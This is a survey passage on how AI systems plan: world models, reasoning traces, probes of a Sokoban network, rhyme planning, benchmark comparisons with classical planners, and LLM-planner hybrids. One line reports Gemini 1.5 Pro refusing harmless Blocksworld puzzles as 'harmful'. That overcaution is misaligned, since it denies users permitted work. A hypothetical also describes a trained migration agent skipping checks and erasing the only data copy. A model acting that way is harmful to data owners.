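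The training data included 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 12 types of robot. Larger models predicted better and completed more tasks. For example, models with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking up an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. The predecessor, *V-JEPA 2* (2025), had already controlled robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its robot training data.

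Better predictions don't solve the whole problem. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested similar models on simulated tasks that took an expert 16 to 53 steps. When the models looked five steps ahead, they reliably picked out good actions only for targets five to ten steps away. Making the prediction network 81 times larger didn't extend this range.

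The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty. The fault lay in the score, which measures how similar a state looks to the goal. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the goal before it can grasp an object, just as the agent in the Sussman anomaly has to put C on the table first. A five-step search sees the detour but not the benefit. For distant goals, the learned model's results were:

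| How the robot planned | Success |
|---|---|
| plan once, looking five steps ahead | 23% |
| replan as it goes | 30% |
| look ahead as far as the goal | 47% |
| replan towards nearby subgoals | 76% |

The subgoals came from an expert's demonstration, which a robot normally wouldn't have. MuZero's value function is another possible remedy because it estimates future reward instead of resemblance to the goal, but it has to be trained on a particular task's rewards.

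### Plans written as text

A language model writes one *token* at a time, meaning a word or part of a word, and each token takes one pass through the network's layers. If the model writes its plan straight away, it has to commit to the first action before writing any of the others. Any looking ahead must happen inside those passes. A reasoning model first writes out possible steps, checks them, and corrects them. For the Sussman anomaly, where C starts on top of A, its text might go through these stages:

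| Step it tries | Resulting blocks | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| B onto C | B on C, C on A | A is at the bottom, so start again |
| C to table | all three on the table | continue |
| A onto B | A on B | B can no longer move, so undo this step |
| B onto C | B on C | continue |
| A onto B | A on B, B on C | goal reached |

This is a search with backtracking that uses the text as memory. Unlike greedy search or A*, it has no systematic list of states still to explore. The model may skip a promising option, return to one it has already rejected, or get the result of a step wrong. It can also save a lot of work by recognizing that A must be clear before anything else, the kind of fact that planners get from landmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which beat the best classical planners in the tests described earlier, is a reasoning model.

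Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that learned to correct itself in this way. But training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward accuracy in every written step. The final plan therefore still needs to be checked with a validator, even when the trace is convincing.

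### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A network might also plan internally, without a search program or written reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from a network that Guez and colleagues trained on Sokoban with reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and keeps a memory between moves.

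The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It was trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait before its first move, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network that had only memorised good reactions shouldn't benefit from waiting, because the puzzle doesn't change. But these tests measure only behaviour, so they can't show what the network computes while it waits.

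Bush and colleagues therefore used *probes* to look inside the network. A probe is a simple program that predicts something from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. One probe predicted, for each square of the warehouse, which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Probes given the activations did far better than probes given only the puzzle. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the map, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked route and found another.

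A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" on the squares of the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90–99% of cases when the edit concerned its own path and in 56–81% when it concerned a box. Random patterns of similar strength worked at most 34% of the time. This is good evidence that the network acts on these plans, though only in simple levels made for the purpose.

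In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on difficult levels with their own network. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Edits to a box's direction worked 49% of the time on average, and in 82% of cases the researchers could send the box in at least one other direction without trapping it. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan.

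The agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, even though every step carried a penalty. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only when forced to wait, it had otherwise pushed its first box about four steps too early. The circling seems mostly to give the agent more time to plan.

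Whether this counts as search is less clear. Bush and colleagues thought it strongly resembled a search from both ends, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans, though they had low confidence in this. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that the network stores its plan in sets of activations, each set laid out like the map and representing one direction. The network marks squares next to boxes and targets, then extends the marks a little on every pass. Walls produce negative signals that travel back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

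Wiping the memory of the 59 sets that hold routes cut the success rate by 58%, while wiping the 37 others cut it by 10%. So the network considers alternatives and discards bad ones, but it never builds a list of possible future states, as A* does. The method also depends on a grid, where each square has its own place in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in other environments.

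### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Researchers have tested whether language models plan by checking whether a model picks a word before it reaches the point of writing it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied this by giving the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that activations for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

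This shows that a model trained to predict the next word can choose a later word in advance and write towards it. That isn't evidence that the model can plan a migration internally, because a rhyme is a single target a few words away, with no preconditions to satisfy before reaching it.

The result also doesn't fully carry over to other models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 openly available models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger ones. But when they altered those activations, only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes depended on them. The other models still relied on the rhyme word in the first line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that edits could change the rhyme that larger Qwen-3 models chose, but the words before it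 didn't set up the new rhyme any better.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations that they don't end up using. These studies mostly cover fairly small models, so they don't settle how far ahead the largest current ones can plan without writing anything down.

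### Why trained planners fail on new tasks

One reason is that training rewards shortcuts that work on the training tasks. The Sokoban network chooses whichever route connects a box to a target first. That is usually the shortest, since routes grow at a steady rate, but the network doesn't compare their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Similarly, if every copy succeeds in the simulator where a migration agent trains, checking the copy only slows the agent down. Reinforcement learning will then teach the agent to skip the check, and on real servers the agent will erase the only complete copy whenever a transfer breaks off.

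Limited computation is another reason. A policy does the same amount of computation before every move, whether the move is obvious or depends on something 50 steps away. Extra time helps, but only up to a point. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to larger warehouses and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every grid up to 15 by 15 but none larger, however much extra time it had. The later study got the network to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the connections that extend routes by 1.4. This suggests the plan had been weakening over long distances, which extra time couldn't fix.

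A planner can also lose track of the current state. Sarrof, Du and colleagues studied when this happens in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026). They asked whether a transformer trained to check short plans can learn to check longer ones without writing out its reasoning.

Transformers are good at counting how often something occurs in a text. For some domains, counting is enough. If every action always changes each fact in its effects, then a fact that starts out false is true exactly when the plan has added it once more than it has deleted it. Sarrof and colleagues describe such domains as *well-formed*. Now take a bag of coloured balls in which adding a colour that is already there does nothing:

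| Action | Red in bag? | Additions minus removals |
|---|---|---|
| add red | yes | 1 |
| add red | yes | 2 |
| remove red | no | 1 |

The count is 1 after both the first and third actions, but the bag contains red only after the first. To determine whether the bag contains red, the transformer has to find the last action that affected red and ignore all earlier actions, however long the plan is.

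Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of training, transformers can learn to check plans of any length in well-formed domains and in domains where actions never delete facts, even with more objects than they saw in training. The theory predicts that they will fail to learn this in some other STRIPS domains and in some domains where an action's effects depend on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, for example, pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, so the transformer must work out whether each light has been switched an odd or even number of times.

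The experimental results were consistent with this. The researchers trained small transformers to check plans of up to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains, fell as plans got longer in the bag example, and was no better than chance in Lights Out. But when they rewrote Lights Out with a separate action for every combination of lights, so that each action had fixed effects, the transformer checked the longer plans perfectly.

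All three migration actions break the rule, because each can run twice in a row without changing anything the second time. Modellers could fix this by adding a precondition that the action's effect isn't already true. That precondition would also stop the agent from copying again after a bad copy, unless the model includes an action that clears B first. Many standard domains need no such changes. For 70% of the domains in the 2023 competition's learning track, the task generators produce only well-formed tasks.

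The theory covers checking plans, not finding them, and it doesn't yet apply to the way most current language models encode word positions. It also excludes written reasoning, which lets a model record the full state after each action, so that it only has to apply one action at a time to the last recorded state. This takes far more text, and one wrong entry can make every later state wrong.

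## Testing learned planners on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

A learned planner may do well on tasks like those in its training and badly on others, so interpreting its test score requires knowing how unfamiliar the test tasks were. Researchers can prove that a search planner returns only valid plans, but they have no such proof for a language model, so they have to test it on many tasks and count how often it succeeds.

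A fair test uses new tasks, because a model may have memorised published ones and their solutions. A program can generate the tasks, for example by choosing a number of blocks and stacking them at random. A validator then checks every plan, because comparing plans with a single reference solution would reject other valid ones, and a language model acting as judge makes mistakes. Strong classical planners should get the same tasks, since solving 60% is impressive if the best of them solves 50%, but poor if it solves every task in a second. The results should include the cost as well as the *coverage*, which is the number of tasks the planner solves.

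Coverage doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, while a language model that fails often returns a plan that doesn't work. An agent without a validator would start carrying out that plan.

### Kinds of novelty

Fresh tasks can still be very similar to old ones. A task can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a planner that copes with one may fail at another:

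| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| names | "copy", "check" and "erase" become "xk4", "qz7" and "mv2" |
| size | the company moves 50 databases instead of one |
| structure | two full servers have to swap databases, so one database must wait on a third server |
| domain | the agent has to run a chemistry laboratory instead |
| rules | halfway through the migration, an administrator makes server B read-only |

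Changing the names in a planning problem doesn't affect a classical planner, because it never uses their meaning. Replacing the names with random strings, known as *obfuscation*, therefore tests how much a language model relies on the meanings of words like "erase". If the rules change during a task, however, a classical planner needs a corrected domain model before it can plan again.

### PlanBench

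Much of the early evidence comes from PlanBench, a set of tests by Subbarao Kambhampati's research group. Its best-known part has 600 tasks from Blocksworld, the domain of the Sussman anomaly. These tasks involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved none of the tasks with five blocks. A revised version of *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 still fell short on most of the Blocksworld tests.

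By 2024, the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, could solve 62.6% of the 600 tasks. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) also tested such models on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same tasks but with misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. Every ordinary model solved less than 5% of these. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer at all, on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

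A planner that worked only from preconditions and effects would do equally well on both versions, so the gap suggests that these models relied heavily on familiar wording.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did far better. Valmeekam and colleagues tested a preview version on several kinds of novelty:

| Blocksworld test | What is new | Result for o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 blocks | nothing | 97.8% solved |
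| same tasks, misleading names | names | 52.8% solved |
| same tasks, random strings | names | 37.3% solved |
| 6–20 blocks, at least 20 steps | size | 23.6% solved |
| 3–5 blocks, impossible goal | structure | 27% recognised as impossible |

The test that used random strings as names also used a different prompt, so the names may not explain all of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%. On the larger tasks, most of the successes needed fewer than 28 steps. When the goal was impossible, the model still wrote a full plan in 54% of cases. With random names, it also called 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

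The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the standard tasks, disguised or not, in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. The model took 40 seconds on ordinary Blocksworld and 111 seconds with random strings, and cost $42 per 100 tasks.

Blocksworld is also an easy domain. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. This method moves each block at most twice and requires no search, although the plan may be longer than necessary. Sokoban has no such method, and o1-preview solved only 12.7% of 55 small levels.

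Some newer models can solve nearly all of PlanBench. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the benchmark's Mystery Blocksworld tasks and did about as well on three other parts. GPT-5.4 solved only 33% of the Mystery tasks on its own, but all of them when it wrote a PDDL description and a classical planner searched for the plan.

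That 33% is weak evidence about what GPT-5.4 can do. GPT-5.4 averaged 28% over the four parts of PlanBench, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in settings, such as how long each model could reason, than from a loss of ability. GPT-5-mini also graded the answers by comparing them with reference solutions, so some valid plans may have been marked wrong.

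### Frontier models against competition planners

In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine language models with Fast Downward, a classical planner, in five domains. The models were strong, but even the best still did not plan reliably.

Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp then ran a much harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench.

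Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA and Scorpion Maidu, a relative of Scorpion that won the competition's satisficing track. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and tested the models again:

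| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
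| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total (360)** | **204** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** |

Older models did much worse. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the normal names and none with random ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved tasks to 93 when the names were randomized.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the choice of domains. Without Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini would have solved 201 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 211. Chance also plays a part, since each model had only one attempt at each task. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with the normal ones, and it's hard to see how removing the normal names could have helped.

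The differences between domains are more informative than the totals. Gemini and GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, while LAMA solved a third. LAMA's version of the FF heuristic treats the single-use spanners as reusable. A language model only has to follow the obvious rule of picking up the spanners on the way.

Classical planners did best in Rovers and Miconic. In Rovers, several vehicles on another planet have to collect samples and send back data, and LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks as Gemini. In Miconic, a lift has to take passengers to their floors. Carrying them one at a time always works, but the plans can be very long, and LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps. The language models probably failed on some of these tasks because they made a mistake somewhere in a long plan, not because they couldn't find a method. They can sometimes get very long plans right, though, and GPT-5 wrote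 one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, so it may have drawn on solutions from its training. It never identified the other four domains. But the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. However, a model might also use a familiar structure without naming it, and the written reasoning can't rule that out.

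This experiment tests new names and larger sizes but not new domains, because all eight domains are public and researchers have written about them for years.

The classical planners need far less computing power than the language models. They run on one processor core and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Gemini wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The comparison covers only satisficing planning, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be optimal.

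### Judging actions and judging what is reachable

During the migration, an agent might need to know whether it can run `erase` now, which it can find out by checking a few preconditions. It might also need to know whether any sequence of actions could leave both servers empty, and that depends on every sequence that could follow.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, investigated whether these are separate abilities. They used *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with eight types of open-ended planning question. Kokel and colleagues report that nearly all models score below 65% on most of these types.

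Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave 1,040 questions to 11 openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters. They then compared several statistical models of the answers, using a method that comes from the design of school exams. The best one gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, *b*₁ and *b*₂:

*P*(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) · σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

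The function σ turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. The model's chance of answering correctly is the product of the two probabilities, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the probabilities are 90% and 30%, the model answers correctly 27% of the time. Raising the 90% to 99% increases that only to about 30%.

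The first ability mattered most for questions about what an action does and whether a plan works, and the second for questions about landmarks and about which facts and actions are reachable. As the Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the first ability improved sharply while the second hardly changed. Writing out more reasoning also improved only the first.

The hardest questions asked for an action that the agent could never carry out from its current state. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they averaged 63% on yes-or-no versions of these questions, where guessing gives 50%. When they had to name such an action, they averaged less than 3%.

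The researchers also gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 a full list of what was reachable, which raised its score on questions about reachable facts from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored only 35%, mostly because its program described the task wrongly. This suggests that producing the list is a large part of the difficulty. The full list did not help with questions about landmarks, but a general method for learning from earlier mistakes raised the score on those from 54% to 65%. The two abilities are therefore probably less distinct than their labels suggest.

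The study leaves out the largest models, which may not have the same weakness. But their results in Sokoban, where a wrong push can be irreversible, fit the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

Newer models can also become much less accurate when tasks get harder. In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about topological properties such as whether things are connected, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning tasks and 18% of the hard ones. People solved nearly all of the easy tasks.

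### Games without instructions

The planning tests above all state the rules, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of small grid games without stated rules. The agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is, and how to reach it, so these games test planning in wholly new domains. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

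By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The games were not fully public, so it is unlikely that memorised solutions explain these results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with similar software.

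The earlier scores therefore understated what the models could do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from retaining its reasoning and condensing its history. An agent that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules again.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, went further by having the model write the rules of a game as a program. Their system checks the program by replaying everything that has happened so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops following the plan as soon as a prediction is wrong. On the 25 public games, this raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 58.7% to 99.2%.

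Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using the older Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| full system | 72.9% |
| no checking against past events | 62.3% |
| no search | 59.2% |
| rules written in prose | 58.8% |
| no stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The version without search shows that knowing the rules was not enough to plan efficiently, even in a small game. In one level, its program correctly predicted all 252 moves the agent had made so far, but the agent had to work out its route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system.

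These games leave some kinds of difficulty untested. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that players can work out many of the rules from changes they see directly or from similar things they already know. It recommends that future games require longer plans and have subgoals that depend more heavily on one another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, calls Astra's ability to build models of new environments impressive. But he considers its robustness the key open question and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

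### Changed rules and missing facts

Rules can also contradict what a model has learned. *Baba Is You* is a puzzle game in which the rules are blocks of text that the player can push around. Breaking up the sentence "Wall is Stop", for example, lets the player walk through walls. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built test levels from the game, including some with rules that defy common sense and some with rules that change partway through.

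Researchers used 45 scenarios to test whether language models assigned a higher probability to the next move that followed from the stated rules or to the one that common sense suggested. When the rules were in English, Llama-3-70B favoured the common-sense move by 18 percentage points and did worse than the much smaller 8B version. When the rules were in code, it favoured the correct move by 29 points. A migration agent could make the same kind of mistake by treating a company's "erase" command as deleting data, even if told that the command only archives it.

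Those models are old, and they had to choose a move without writing out any reasoning. The 45 scenarios also didn't include the levels with changing rules. The experiment shows that familiar words can override unusual rules, but it provides little evidence about how current models cope with a change mid-task.

When information is missing, a planner has to decide whether to guess or look. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks in which an agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building. The agent knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. One strategy was to guess the missing connections and plan all the way to the coin. The other was to plan only with connections the agent had seen.

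Both strategies solved about the same share of the tasks. Guessing led to many more failed moves and, without further information, barely reduced the number of calls to the model. When the researchers gave the guessing agents accurate statistics (for example, that one room lies west of another 83% of the time), guessing took about 40% fewer calls than exploring. The exploring agents never received these statistics, so part of the advantage came from better information.

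The models treated the statistics almost as facts, although a connection with a probability of 83% is missing about one time in six. A wrong assumption does little harm in a building where the agent can turn round. But if server B has enough free space in 83% of migrations, an agent that assumes there is enough space and doesn't check the copy could erase the only complete version of the data. The study didn't test inaccurate statistics, which would make such assumptions even riskier.

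### Can language models plan?

Kambhampati's *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* argues that LLMs can do neither. In his view, they only appear to plan, through "universal approximate retrieval", which means putting together patterns from training instead of searching for a solution. The best evidence was the collapse in models' performance on Mystery Blocksworld. His claim fitted the models of the time and still fits GPT-4.1, which solved none of the obfuscated competition tasks.

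His group already treated o1 as something new. Their first study of it, published a week after its release, was titled *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), where LRM stands for "large reasoning model". In the later paper, Valmeekam and colleagues described o1 as an approximate reasoner but said its plans were still unreliable.

Some language models can now plan. A validator accepted 231 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for tasks with random names, including many in domains the model never identified. Some of the classical planners that won the last competition solved fewer tasks. Retrieval might explain part of this result, since the structure of those domains was familiar. It is a much weaker explanation for the results on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra had to discover the rules for itself and then used fewer actions than most people.

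Coverage doesn't show whether a model searches systematically through possible states, which one could argue is necessary for real planning. That question matters less to someone who needs a migration plan, since a valid plan works however the planner found it.

The practical objections have held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks even with the normal names, and its plans still need checking by a validator with a correct domain model. In tests, language models have also been poor at recognising impossible tasks. o1-preview recognised only about a quarter of the impossible Blocksworld tasks, and the systems that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested did worse. Where a good domain model already exists, a classical planner often solves the same task in seconds on an ordinary computer.

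## Combining language models with symbolic planners

Language models can plan without a domain model but give no guarantees, while classical planners give guarantees but may search for far too long. Combining the two can make up for some of these weaknesses. One combination, described earlier, has the language model translate the task into PDDL for a planner. In the others, it supplies part of the planning itself:

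| What the language model supplies | Calls to the model | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| whole plans, which a validator accepts or rejects | one or more per task | accepted plans are valid |
| possible next steps and their scores, throughout a search | often hundreds per task | nothing |
| the code that defines the search | about 2 to 10 per domain | valid plans, if the code is correct |
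| a heuristic | 25 per domain in the main study | valid plans |
| a heuristic with a proof | one long session per domain | valid and optimal plans |
| a program that solves every task in a domain | at least two per domain | nothing, unless a validator checks each plan |

### Proposing whole plans

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a loop in which a language model writes a plan and a set of programs called *critics* checks it. Hard critics, such as a validator, check that the plan is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and can themselves be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again until every hard critic accepts the plan or the loop reaches its limit. For the database migration, the loop might go like this:

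| Round | Proposed plan | Validator's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨copy, erase⟩ | step 2 can't run, because B isn't checked |
| 2 | ⟨check, copy, erase⟩ | step 1 can't run, because B has no data |
| 3 | ⟨copy, check, erase⟩ | valid |

The loop is sound if its hard critics are sound, regardless of how good the language model is. It isn't complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan.

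GPT-4 solved 34% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks on its own and 82% with up to 15 rounds of feedback from a validator. If every round had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 rounds would solve 1 − 0.66¹⁵ = 99.8% of the tasks, so the model probably kept proposing bad plans for the same difficult tasks. When the tasks used misleading names, GPT-4 solved 4.3% on its own. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would solve 48%, but GPT-4 solved only about 10% with validator feedback, so the feedback didn't make up for how rarely the model proposed good plans.

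The validator also has to be separate from the language model. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. Letting GPT-4 criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected some correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones. Current reasoning models are probably better at checking their work, but passing their checks still doesn't prove that a plan is valid.

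### Guiding a search step by step

A language model can also take part in the search itself. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested this on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes possible next calculations. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10.
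2. GPT-4 judges three times whether each set of remaining numbers can "surely", "maybe" or "impossibly" reach 24.
3. The search keeps the five most promising sets and repeats the process until one number is left.

Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote its reasoning in a single pass. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already failed after the first calculation, so keeping several options open helped. When Tree of Thoughts kept only the best option at each step, it solved 45%.

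The method does not guarantee a correct solution, because GPT-4 may get a calculation wrong or misjudge and discard the only numbers that lead to one. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz and colleagues explain that calling a language model throughout a search is so slow that researchers have to limit how many states the search explores. This makes the search incomplete, meaning it can miss a solution that exists.

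The search expands up to 11 sets of numbers per puzzle, one at the start and five before each of the other two calculations. If GPT-4 proposes eight calculations for each set and judges each result three times, it generates about 275 responses per puzzle. But there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to carry out the three calculations, and an ordinary program can try them all in well under a second.

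### Writing the search code once

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had the language model write such a program. It wrote a *successor function*, which returns the states one action away from a given state, and a *goal test*, which checks whether a state meets the goal. A standard search algorithm then used these two functions to look for a solution. This approach solved every test task in four kinds of search problem with only a few calls to the model. The methods they compared it with needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were less accurate.

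The plans are only as reliable as the successor function and the goal test. If the successor function returns states that can't follow from the current one, the search may produce an invalid plan. If it leaves out states, the search may miss a valid plan or wrongly report that none exists. A faulty goal test can end the search too early, for example by accepting 24 and 1 as a solution although the player still has to use the 1.

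In the original method, an expert looked for these mistakes. *Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues, replaced the expert's feedback with unit tests, small checks with known answers. One test catches a successor function that goes from 1, 1, 4 and 6 straight to 6 and 5, because each calculation should reduce the count of numbers by exactly one. Other tests apply to every domain, such as one that requires each function to finish within a second. When a test fails, the system sends the model the error and asks for a correction.

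Cao and colleagues found that five language models needed an average of 2 to 10 calls per domain, compared with 2.2 to 3.8 for GPT-4 with an expert's help. In each of five domains, most of the models reached 100% accuracy in at least one of five runs, but not necessarily in all five. Unit tests can't show that code is free of errors, so the researchers still validated every solution.

### Writing a heuristic

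For large tasks, the search also needs a heuristic, which a language model can also write. In the 2025 study mentioned earlier, Corrêa and colleagues gave a model the PDDL domain, two training tasks, example heuristics from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times to get 25 candidate heuristics in Python. They ran greedy search with each candidate on 99 training tasks and kept the one that solved the most.

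The test tasks were generally much larger. In Blocksworld, the largest training task had 29 blocks, while the largest test task had 488. The heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of the 720 test tasks, compared with 243 for the FF heuristic in the same planner:

| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF heuristic | DeepSeek R1's heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 22 |
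| Floortile | 10 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 59 |
| **Total (720)** | **243** | **373** |

In Spanner, R1's heuristic avoids the FF heuristic's mistake of reusing spanners. It assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough. But in Floortile, where robots must paint a grid of tiles without trapping themselves, R1's heuristic did worse than FF.

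The planner, Pyperplan, is a slow teaching program written in Python. Even so, R1's heuristics solved more tasks than any of the six traditional heuristics tested in Fast Downward, which is written in much faster C++. The best of the six solved 324 tasks. All of these tests used plain greedy search with one heuristic, so they don't show that the method beats a full planner such as LAMA, which combines several techniques.

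Writing 25 heuristics with R1 cost about $0.77 per domain. Testing them could take much more computing, up to 206 hours of processor time if all 25 ran for the full five minutes on each of 99 tasks. But this happens only once per domain, and planning new tasks requires no calls to the language model.

### Why a bad heuristic can't make a plan invalid

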